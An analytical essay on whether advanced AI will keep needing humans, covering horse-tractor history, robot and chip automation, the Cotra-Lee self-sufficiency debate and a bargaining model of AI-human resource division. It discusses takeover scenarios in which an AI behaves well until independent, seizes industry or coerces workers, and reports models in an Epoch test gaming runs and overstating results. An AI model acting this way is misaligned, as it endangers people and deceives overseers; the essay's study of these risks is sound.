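The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that human workers might go the way of the horses that tractors had replaced. Machines had at first made horses more valuable. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses pulled them to and from the station, and the number of horses and mules on American farms rose about fivefold between 1850 and 1910. Then came cars, lorries and tractors. Government counts give approximately these figures:

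| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | 26 million | 0.2 million |
| 1930 | 19 million | 0.9 million |
| 1940 | 14 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The number of horses and mules fell by almost 90 per cent in 40 years. This was the result of separate decisions by farmers and haulage businesses, none of whom had to want fewer horses in the world. A horse eats even when there is no work, while a tractor burns fuel only when it runs. Before tractors, roughly a quarter of American cropland went to feeding horses and mules, and a farmer who replaced them could use that land to grow crops to sell. Owners bred fewer foals and sent many animals to slaughter, some of them for pet food.

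The number of horses later recovered somewhat, because people enjoy having them around rather than because farmers needed them to pull ploughs again. The American Horse Council, an industry group, puts the current population at between six and seven million, most of them kept for riding, racing or company. The older counts covered only farms, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but some recovery is clear.

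Unlike horses, which had no claim to the land that fed them when their work lost its value, people own land, houses and shares. Those who own shares in AI companies may become richer as their own work becomes less valuable. People can also vote for taxes and pensions, go on strike, and see a change coming. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, 2015) similarly argues that people can own capital and use politics to avoid the horses' fate. These are strong reasons not to expect the same outcome, at least as long as property rights and elections determine who gets what.

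Even if AI had no use for people, they could still farm, build and trade with each other, as they did before AI existed. American horses, by contrast, could hardly go back to an earlier life, because the continent's native horses had died out thousands of years before Europeans brought new ones. For the same reason, the three million animals left in 1960 were three million more than there would have been if people had never brought any. As with farm chickens, though, their number is little guide to how well they lived.

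The comparison with horses may be too reassuring in one respect. People no longer need horses for most work, and today's horses exist largely because people like them. An AI that didn't care about people might have no such reason to keep them around once they stopped being useful.

### What became of the partner that was no longer needed

| Partnership | Who withdrew | What happened to the other side | How long it took | Whether it was reversible |
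| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants and root fungi | Some plants | Most fungi could live on other plants | Up to millions of years | Sometimes, but rarely once the plant had a substitute |
| Acacias and ants | The trees | One ant species lost ground and another did not | At most 10 years | Probably, if browsing resumed |
| Clover and bacteria | Unclear | Clover later grew 55% less without fertiliser | At most 33 years | Unknown |
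| Two strains of *E. coli* | The strain that became independent | It died out | Less than 40 days | No, since the other strain was gone |
| Americans and working horses | The owners | Numbers fell by almost 90% | About 40 years | Partly, in a different role |

The acacias and the horses are the clearest evidence that a partner provides less support when it needs less help. In both cases, the other partner was as able and willing to work as before. The plants and root fungi suggest that a long history together doesn't prevent this, since some plants dropped fungi that their ancestors had relied on for over a hundred million years. None of these cases suggests that a partner will keep providing support out of habit or gratitude.

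These cases also give little support to the fear that whoever stops needing a partner will usually attack it. The plants didn't destroy the fungi they abandoned, and the acacias didn't drive out their ants. Horses came closest to being attacked, but their owners killed them to save on feed and sell the meat, not because the horses were a threat. Losing support was still enough to ruin a partner that had no other source of it. The methionine-dependent bacteria had only one possible supplier, while the fungi could turn to other plants.

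Competition for resources could make abandonment worse for people than it was for the fungi. A plant that drops its fungi has no more use for the sugar and soil they live on than any other plant does. AI and people would still need the same electricity, land and metals. The horses faced this problem too, because the fields that grew their oats could grow food for sale. An AI that no longer needed people might therefore have a reason to take over the resources they used, even if it was not hostile to them. Whether it could do so would depend on who owned those resources and who could defend them.

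All five cases involve partnerships that weakened or ended, so we can't use them to estimate how likely this is. Many partnerships last extremely well when neither side finds a good substitute, as Werner and colleagues' estimate of about 25 losses in more than 350 million years shows. We also can't use the times in the table to predict how long people would have. Alternatives for fungi and plants had to evolve, whereas farmers could buy a tractor as soon as one was cheaper than a team of horses. For AI, the pace depends on how soon machines can supply what people supply now, and on whether their builders choose to use them that way.

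## What AI still needs from people

In late 2026 people do nearly all the physical work that keeps AI running, and a shrinking share of the intellectual work. Machines could take over some of these jobs much more easily than others. AI would also suffer from some losses within hours and from others only after years. These are rough estimates:

| What people supply | How far machines could replace them now | How soon AI would suffer if people stopped |
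| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and programming | AI writes most of the leading labs' code but is much worse at inventing methods | Existing systems would keep running but improve more slowly |
| New training data and feedback | Far in mathematics and programming, less in physical work | Months or years |
| Money and legal standing | Hardly at all under current law | Weeks or months, as bills went unpaid |
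| Electricity | Computers do much of the controlling, but people do the repairs | Hours to weeks |
| Data-centre repair | Very little | Days to months |
| Chips | Machines do most routine production, but people maintain the machines | Years, as old chips failed |
| Construction, mining and transport | Partly, with people at many steps | Days for fuel, years for new buildings and metals |

AI depends on people only for what they haven't yet supplied. A model has already learned from the books and web pages in its training data, so people can't withdraw that help by going on strike. Similarly, a chip delivered last week will probably work for years.

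Legal standing is an unusual need because people created it by making laws. An AI system generally can't own a building or sign a contract, so a company does this on its behalf. A robot couldn't take over the company's legal role, but a change in the law could make that role unnecessary. Even under current law, an AI might need only one person willing to sign for it. Paying customers are harder to replace because their money buys the chips and electricity, though more of them could in time be businesses that AI largely runs.

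### Research, programming and training data

AI's need for human thinking is falling first. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, wrote that the vast majority of the people he meets at leading labs now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation still did less work than people in June 2026, but that the organisation now logs 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human labour.

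These figures measure effort, and a company can get a lot of effort from agents while still relying on people for the hardest parts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried to test one of those parts. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on graphics chips and no internet access. They had to invent a way of further training a language model that worked better than a strong existing method. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to know. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

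GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 per cent of the gain from the human technique, after Epoch accounted for how much the model's method slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Two newer models also fell short of the human technique, even though they had probably seen it in training, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

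A single technique is a narrow test, and since this one was a published success, many human researchers with the same budget would probably have fallen short too. Owen and Bye also call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. Their tasks mostly involve software. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on a broader range of real office tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. People still have to check AI's research, partly because AI doesn't report its own failures reliably.

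AI also needs less human feedback in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. But human data still helps robots learn physical skills. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure reported on trials of humanoid robots tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56 per cent of the trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

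Robots can produce some of this data by practising, but slowly. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a training centre in the Chinese city of Cixi with 40 robots and mock-ups of local workplaces. Its operators expect the centre to provide a little over 90 hours of useful training a day when fully running, or about two and a quarter hours per robot.

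### Humanoid robots at work

People do much of the world's repair work in places built for human bodies, which have ladders, door handles and narrow gaps behind machines. Humanoid robots are the most direct substitute for these workers. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter.

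Other counts differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) put global shipments for the first half at about 19,100. A Chinese industry group claimed over 40,000 from China alone, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the group did not disclose how it counted.

Most of these robots don't do anything AI needs. According to Counterpoint, over 60 per cent went to entertainment, data collection and research, and about 19 per cent greeted or served the public. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics, together roughly 4,000 robots in six months. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and other public places.

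The robots working in factories have narrow jobs. On a line making seat belt parts, a robot called the G2 tapped holes in as little as 12.9 seconds each, compared with about 18 for a worker. In car plants, people were still faster in August, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). The Chinese company Aitu told reporters that its robots correctly separate pieces of one type of fabric, for one product, 97 per cent of the time. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, said that robots perform single processes well but can't yet run a whole production flow without people.

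A robot with a 97 per cent success rate would still need people, because errors add up. If a garment took ten steps and the robot got each one right 97 per cent of the time, it would finish only about 74 per cent of garments without a mistake, and somebody would have to deal with the rest.

### Chip plants and data centres

Chip plants already automate most of their routine work, and the people who remain mainly keep the equipment running. Chipmakers have now started to automate that work too. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, reports that Samsung has set up an organisation to put robots in its chip plants. Samsung will probably begin with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that in November Boston Dynamics, Hyundai's robotics company, was about to begin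 field tests of its Atlas humanoid at a large chip plant.

Samsung and its rivals SK Hynix and Micron are also reportedly agreeing on charging standards for the mobile robots in their plants. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, describes this as groundwork for plants with no people in them. Uko (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*, explains that common standards could let robots from different manufacturers share chargers. Companies that are still agreeing on charging standards are a long way from running a plant without staff. But competitors wouldn't cooperate on chargers unless they expected to own a lot of robots.

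A data centre needs fewer people than a chip plant. Its technicians replace failed parts, find faulty cables and fix leaking cooling pipes. Software can move work away from a broken machine, so a data centre could run for some time without repairs, though it would lose capacity. A failed pump or transformer could shut it down much sooner.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, has proposed a milestone for when AI no longer needs people. A population of AI systems is *self-sufficient* if it has enough physical infrastructure to keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. This infrastructure includes the chips AI runs on, the industries that make and power them, and robots to build and maintain all of it.

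Such a population would first have to keep itself running by repairing and eventually replacing power plants, buildings and machines. It would also have to grow. It could begin by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those gains would run out. Then it would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, put up buildings for the chips and find power for them. As good sites and materials ran short, it would need new technology to replace them. It would also have to survive rare disasters such as severe solar storms.

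The milestone depends on both how capable AI is and what people have built. Suppose AI could run robots that repair power stations, but power companies still sent human crews. If everyone then died, AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra thinks the delay between capability and deployment would be short, because AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate, and expects obstacles such as regulation to add no more than a couple of years. Rapid automation seems more likely at AI labs than at power companies and mines, which replace equipment slowly and answer to many more regulators.

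In June 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee (Cotra and Lee). Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

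### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whether today's robots are limited more by their bodies or by their intelligence. Lee stresses that the human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Cotra suspects that robots lack intelligence more than dexterity, in which case better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Figure's jump from 9 to 56 per cent supports Cotra, since it came from different training. Lee's view fits Aitu's experience with fabric, which Lou compares to picking up tofu. A robot that has learned to handle one material may struggle with the next. Lee concedes that people could redesign other machines to suit clumsy robots, for instance by adding bigger knobs.

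Lee thinks reliability is an even bigger obstacle. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth having. If ten million robots each broke down once a week and took a person four hours to fix, repairs would keep a million people in full-time work. If each broke down once a year, about 19,000 people would be enough. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, had built 20,000 by September 2026, and it too regards long-term maintenance as a separate challenge from building a prototype or mass-producing it.

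The number of robots matters as well. Lee thinks replacing human labour would take a hundred million or a billion robots, and he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to that many. Counterpoint projects shipments of over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If shipments then doubled every year, manufacturers would have shipped about 51 million by the end of 2035. Professional forecasts are lower. IDC (2026) expects shipments to pass 510,000 by 2030, compared with 800,000 if they doubled every year. Gizmochina (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035. With steady growth to that level, manufacturers would have shipped about 7 million robots in total, and many of those would have worn out by then.

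Lee also doubts that general-purpose robots are the cheapest way to automate most jobs. A simpler machine bolted to the floor can often do 95 or 99 per cent of the work if a person carries the parts over and fixes it when it breaks. People and robots would then keep working together for a long time. The leftover jobs are small but scattered among mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs eventually, much as training on a very broad range of text taught models to code, converse and write essays at around the same time.

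AI still needs some knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what was missing by experiment, though it would do the job badly at first.

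Lee wonders how profitable automating a chip plant would be, since replacing the staff saves their wages but may not produce chips much faster. The interviewer, Clara Collier, replies that a shortage of people with the right training holds back new chip plants in the United States. Cotra adds that AI companies are already straining the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which isn't expanding fast enough for the demand Cotra expects in a year or two. Samsung's decision to automate maintenance first supports Cotra's view, because Lee had assumed that chip plants would go on needing people to fix the machines. Collier also points out that profit may be a weaker motive further up the supply chain. Thousands of obscure components go into chips and power stations, and automating the production of any one may not earn much.

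AI might also bypass robots. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades, because living things do some jobs in ways engineers can't yet imitate. For example, aeroplanes outperform birds in many respects, but nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. Progress on this route is especially hard to forecast because counting robots would not measure it.

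Lee's points about repair and scattered work are good reasons to expect delays, but they give less support for putting the chance below 10 per cent for the next 20 years, because AI much more capable than today's would be working on those problems. Cotra's forecast has the opposite weakness, because it requires machines to take over every essential job within ten years, including dull ones in remote places that few companies are now trying to automate.

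### Whether killing everyone would destroy the AI too

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts replies that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself. The power grid has countless parts that break, and people run the power stations and make the replacements. Graphics chips last about five to seven years, and only a few companies, spread around the world, can carry out each step in making new ones.

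An AI might be able to do all this work itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying. If it killed everyone before trying, its survival would depend on untested skills. Practising first would give people a chance to notice, since running a chip plant or a power grid is much harder to hide than a bad intention. This argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI without them might not mind being destroyed, though it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources.

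A reader objected that AI Impacts hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so had missed some obvious ways around it. For instance, instead of keeping every data centre going, the AI might run a small number of copies for years on spare chips and solar panels while a few robots learned to make replacements. This would still be risky, but less so than the argument assumes.

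*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could use people's supply chain instead of building its own from scratch. It could run on existing computers and take control of existing industrial machines. It could then use existing robots to build better robot factories, or DNA laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed anything from people.

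Both sides could be right. An AI that relies on human infrastructure needs people alive to run it, so AI Impacts has a sound reason to think that a self-interested AI wouldn't kill everyone now. But the same AI could take control while people were still working, or behave well until it no longer needed them. It might not have to practise doing their work in secret; Samsung, for example, is open about its robot team. If companies use AI to run power stations and chip plants because this saves money, people will see that as progress, and AI will get its practice through ordinary business.

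AI Impacts also considers whether an AI could persuade or enslave the people whose skills it lacked. It thinks this would be hard because so many people in so many countries have those skills. That is true for now, and how long it stays true depends on how quickly the number of such people falls.

### How to tell whether AI needs people less

Nobody has a good estimate of how many people it takes to sustain today's AI systems. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee didn't dispute this. Cotra wants researchers to map everything that goes into producing and running AI, record which steps people do and which machines do, and repeat the exercise to see how the total changes. TSMC's plants and the power industry would be obvious places to start.

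Epoch AI has made a first attempt to measure how much AI still depends on people for intellectual work. It divided the work of a leading AI company's researchers into over sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings would show which tasks still need people. The ratings reflect Epoch's own judgement, so a test such as the one Owen and Bye describe is a useful check.

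Both Cotra and Lee would watch the number and quality of humanoid robots that manufacturers make, and Lee would pay particular attention to what the robots cost to buy and repair. If specialised machines improved quickly but humanoids remained rare, Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra, however, would count any automation of an important step as progress towards self-sufficiency.

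The share of work that is automated can understate how much people are still needed. If making a chip takes 100 steps and machines can do 99 of them, the work is 99 per cent automated, but the chip still can't be made without people. Biologists found out how much Jeon's amoebae needed their bacteria by removing the bacteria, and companies could test their need for people in a similar way. They could leave a chip plant or data centre running for a week with nobody inside or controlling it remotely, and record how much its output fell.

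The result of a test without human help would depend on how long it lasted. A data centre might lose no output in an hour, a little in a week and nearly all of it in ten years. Any estimate of AI's independence, meaning the share of its output it could still produce without human help, therefore needs to specify a period. A plant could also pass while using spare parts that people had made elsewhere, so tests of single sites would overstate the independence of the whole system. Regular tests would still give governments and developers some warning that AI was becoming more independent, which matters if they want to secure terms from AI while it still needs people.

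### Needing some people and needing humanity

If AI needs 40 million people today, that is about one person in 200. Those workers need others to feed them, treat them when they are ill and train their successors. If each worker needed four people to do this, the total would be 200 million, or roughly one person in 40. Customers add many more while AI companies depend on their money, but an AI that directly controlled the mines and power stations wouldn't need customers.

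The number of people AI needs could fall a long way before AI became self-sufficient. Cotra describes a weaker milestone at which millions of robots do nearly all the physical work and a few thousand people do the rest. These people wouldn't need to be experts, because they could wear cameras and earpieces and AI could tell them what to do. Lee agrees that AI could run a society through people in this way a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. But he thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because someone has to be on site when a machine jams, for example at a mine in Chile. He also hopes people wouldn't accept this arrangement.

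Whether an AI needs thousands of people or millions matters for safety. An AI that needs tens of millions needs something like a working economy, including its governments, companies and families. An AI that needs a few thousand could pay them, threaten them or find sympathetic volunteers. Cotra therefore considers these weaker milestones more useful for policy than full self-sufficiency, which would come later.

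The earpieces would also make each worker easier to replace. A chip engineer whose knowledge isn't written down can bargain, but someone who follows instructions has less bargaining power when billions of others could follow them too. How much influence people kept would then depend on who controlled the few things AI couldn't get elsewhere. An AI that needed 5,000 people to carry parts and clear jams would have a reason to keep about that many alive and fit for work, but that need wouldn't give it a reason to let them choose their work or to support anyone else.

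## What bargaining guarantees to the side that is needed less

An AI that needs people has a reason to share resources with them, but it may not have to share much. Mohseni calculates how much with a model, published in November 2026, that treats humanity and the AI population as two parties dividing one stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials.

### How the model works

People get a share *x* of the resources and the AI gets the rest. People's welfare is

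*u*<sub>H</sub> = 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>

People's welfare is 0 when they have nothing and rises towards 1, with each extra bit of resources adding less than the one before. The number *s* measures how much people can do with what they have. Before AI, *s* was 1 and people had all the resources, so their welfare was about 0.63, which is their no-interaction baseline. AI makes people more productive, so they can reach 0.63 with less. If AI raises *s* to 4, a quarter of the resources is enough. Mohseni calls this share *x*<sub>h</sub>.

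The AI has a goal of its own that takes resources to pursue. Its progress depends on its capability κ, which is how much of the goal it can achieve per unit of resources, and on its independence θ, which is the share of its output it could still produce without human help. It also depends on whether people's share of the resources, *x*, is at least *x̄*, the share they need to keep working and maintain their institutions. If it is, the AI produces κ(1 − *x*). If it isn't, people stop being useful and the AI produces only θκ(1 − *x*).

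Suppose κ is 10, θ is 0.5 and *x̄* is 0.1. An AI that took everything would produce 5. If it left people 20 per cent, it would produce 8, so it would do better by supporting them even if it didn't care about them.

Alignment, α, is how much the AI does care. Its payoff is

*u*<sub>A</sub> = (1 − α) × (its goal output) + α × (human welfare)

At α = 0 only its own goal counts, and at α = 1 only human welfare does.

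The model also needs the two disagreement points. If talks fail, people lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI welfare, and the AI gets what it could produce alone. The two sides then settle on the share that maximises

(*u*<sub>H</sub> − *d*<sub>H</sub>)<sup>1−*p*</sup> × (*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)<sup>*p*</sup>

where *d*<sub>H</sub> and *d*<sub>A</sub> are the disagreement points. This is a version of a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each bracket is what one side gains by agreeing, and the rule picks the split that makes the product of the gains as large as possible. The number *p* is the AI's bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience and speed. At 0.5 the two gains count equally. As *p* approaches 1, the AI gets the best terms that people would still accept.

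### The most an uncaring AI would pay

Take an AI with α = 0. Alone it produces κθ, and with people's help it produces κ(1 − *x*), so it gains from cooperating only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. People are better off than before AI only if *x* is more than *x*<sub>h</sub>, and they stay useful only if it is at least *x̄*. A share that meets all three conditions exists only if

θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*<sub>h</sub>)

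With *x*<sub>h</sub> at 0.25 and *x̄* at 0.1, exchange can no longer leave both sides better off once θ reaches 0.75. At that point, people would be responsible for a quarter of the AI's output, so the AI would have to give up everything it gained from them to restore their old welfare.

The condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that is ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with people's help and without it, so growing capability alone doesn't end the exchange.

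If a breakdown would cost people 30 per cent of their pre-AI welfare, their disagreement point is 0.44. With the other numbers unchanged, the model gives these results for an uncaring AI:

| AI's independence θ | Most it would give people | Welfare if people got all of that | Welfare with equal bargaining power | Welfare if the AI has nearly all the power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
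| 0.50 | 50% | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | No deal | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |

People fall below 0.63 once θ passes about 0.62. At θ = 0.7 some deals would leave both sides better off, but two sides with equal bargaining power don't reach one. At 0.8 every deal that both sides would accept leaves people worse off than before AI, but they should still accept one. At 0.9 people would need at least 10 per cent of the resources to be any use, and the AI would gain nothing by giving them that much.

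### What a strong bargainer can get away with

The last column is the same in every row. An uncaring AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people either what keeps them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is more. Here the first is a welfare of 0.33 and the second is 0.44, so people get 0.44, which takes about 15 per cent of the resources. The AI can hold them to 0.44 even when it needs them for three-quarters of its output. If people would lose nothing when talks failed, the same AI would have to give them 0.63.

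This case is extreme, because an AI whose power supply would fail within days if people stopped working would be in a hurry to settle. It might not get that much bargaining power until it was already fairly independent.

Mohseni traces one possible path on which the AI's independence, capability and bargaining power rise together, as does how much a breakdown would hurt people. With the numbers chosen for this path, a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until θ reaches 0.67. But from about θ = 0.34, when the AI still needs people for two-thirds of its output, the deals actually reached leave people worse off than they were before AI. Across 16,384 combinations of numbers, a mutually beneficial exchange was possible in 62 per cent of cases but occurred in 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but the results suggest that people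 could lose out well before AI stops needing them.

### How much an AI would have to care

At θ = 1 people add nothing to the AI's output, so an AI that gives them resources must either care about them or fear them. Restoring their old welfare costs the AI κ*x*<sub>h</sub> of its own goal and gives people 0.63. An AI that doesn't fear people will think this worthwhile only if

α > κ*x*<sub>h</sub> / (κ*x*<sub>h</sub> + 0.63)

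At κ = 10 the AI gives up 2.5 units of its goal, so α has to be more than about 0.80, which means the AI has to value a unit of human welfare about four times as much as a unit of its goal. At κ = 100 it gives up 25 units, so α has to be more than about 0.98, and the AI has to value human welfare about forty times as much. α has to exceed these minimums however the two sides divide the gains. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, α has to be higher still, above 0.87 and 0.99, because the AI stops giving as soon as the next bit of resources is worth more to its goal than to people.

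The values of α also depend on the units chosen for welfare, which are arbitrary. If welfare ran from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the minimum at κ = 10 would be 0.04 instead of 0.80, though the AI would behave in exactly the same way. An α of 0.98 therefore doesn't mean "98 per cent aligned", and nobody could measure it in a real system. On any fixed scale, though, the minimum rises towards 1 as κ grows. On the scale from 0 to 100, it is 0.28 at κ = 100 and 0.98 at κ = 10,000.

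The required α approaches 1 only if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that the value it gets from extra resources grows without limit, relative to what people would get from them, as its capability grows. An AI that wanted to solve as many mathematics problems as possible might have such goals, but one that wanted to run a single museum well would not. When Mohseni repeated the calculations with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, no combination required an α of 0.9 or more, compared with 42 per cent of combinations when the value did grow.

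Training could also teach an AI to value something measurable that only partly reflects welfare, such as thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o's case. If real welfare makes up a quarter of that measure and nothing affects the rest, an AI with an α of 0.9 bargains like one with an α of 0.69.

### What the proofs leave open

All of these results follow mathematically from the model's assumptions. The limit on exchange and the minimum α don't depend on Nash's rule, but the results about strong bargainers require a rule that takes into account what each side would have if talks failed. Mohseni tried two other standard rules, and the typical α required of a highly independent AI was still about 0.96. Another theorem is that, whenever the two sides reach a deal, people's share never rises when the AI becomes more independent or gains bargaining power, or when a breakdown becomes more harmful to people.

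Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that these three things will happen as AI grows more capable. The robots and automated chip plants now in development are evidence that AI will become more independent, but there is much less evidence about bargaining power. Mohseni's results on selection among AI systems and on promises that a growing AI might break depend on further assumptions.

The fourth assumption is that people's power to damage AI will shrink relative to what AI can produce. In the model, γ is the damage people can do as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. At θ = 1, a self-interested AI will leave people better off than before only if γ is more than *x*<sub>h</sub>, which is 0.25 here. If people could destroy 4 units of output, γ would be 0.4 for an AI with a capability of 10, so it would have to make them a good offer. An AI with a capability of 100 wouldn't have to, because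 γ would be only 0.04.

But people can also hurt an AI by keeping resources from it, and this harm grows with the AI's capability. Most of Mohseni's results set γ to zero, which means that when talks fail the AI does as well as if it had all the resources. Yet people in the example keep 70 per cent of their old welfare, which they could hardly do without any land or energy. If people could instead keep 40 per cent of the resources when talks failed, even a fully independent AI would accept any deal that left people less than 40 per cent. With the AI's technology, people need only 25 per cent to be as well off as before, so they could trade some of their land for technology and end up better off.

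The relationship wouldn't be a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people had never existed, but most people would presumably be happy with it. It would last only as long as law, force or the AI's own restraint kept an AI that wanted those resources from taking them.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. Noah Smith made this argument about AI in Noahpinion in March 2024. Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor produces $200. If the computing power that runs the AI doctor could instead produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, it should be used for engineering while the human sees the patient. The AI is the better doctor, but using it as one would produce $1,000 less than using it as an engineer. The human has a *comparative advantage* in medicine, meaning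 that less is lost by having the human do it.

Many readers objected that AI would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that computing power used for one thing can't be used for another, however much of it there is. As AI makes society richer, its best uses become more valuable, so people could earn more and more doing the jobs that AI isn't used for.

Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage could keep people useful, in which case θ stays below 1. But people will be better off than before AI only if what they add is worth more than the share they need. If people add 5 per cent to the AI's output but need 25 per cent of the resources, they can't earn enough, even though they have a comparative advantage in something. They may not even get the 5 per cent if other people offer the same work for less.

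*On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about ordinary jobs, noting that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any particular level. In a model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), introducing AI lowers specialists' wages by 30 per cent and coordinators' by 46 per cent without reducing employment.

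Smith's argument works when something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, as a shortage of computing power does. The exception, which Smith describes as scary, is when the limit is something people also need, such as energy. If companies could turn more energy directly into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. Comparative advantage didn't protect America's working horses from similar competition for resources.

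Smith doubted that this would happen to people, because chip plants are so expensive and hard to build that energy is far from the only limit on AI, and because governments would probably step in before people starved. When Noahpinion republished the essay in 2026, Smith added that the real economic danger of AI is that it will take too much land and energy, and called for some legal limit on how much data centres can use. So even the best-known argument from comparative advantage now relies on laws to protect people's share of resources. Such laws could work well, but they would protect people because governments could enforce them, whether or not AI needed human labour.

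### Wages when AI can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) analyses an economy in which enough computing power can replace any kind of human work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as is probably true of producing energy, and *supplementary* if it can, as may be true of crafts and hospitality. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, even where leaving some of it to people might seem more efficient, because a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently.

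A worker is then worth at most the computing power it would take to replace them. If replacing a plumber took computing power that could otherwise produce $50,000 of goods a year, the plumber couldn't earn more than $50,000. In Restrepo's basic model, that limit stays the same even if the economy grows a thousandfold, whereas Smith expects it to keep rising. When Restrepo lets AI do scientific research too, the equations imply that better technology keeps raising wages, but more slowly than total output. Either way, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. If all human workers together could do the same work as 10 units of computing power, their share would be at most 10 per cent in an economy with 90 units of actual computing power, and at most 0.01 per cent in one with 99,990.

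Workers could still live well on a small share of a huge economy. Restrepo proves that total wages don't fall below their pre-AI level. If they did, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI, and produce what they used to. Some workers could still lose badly, for instance if AI suddenly learned to do the last job only they could do.

The proof assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. But a zone without AI would have to compete with AI for land and energy. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both, and adds that people own the land and would collect rent on it.

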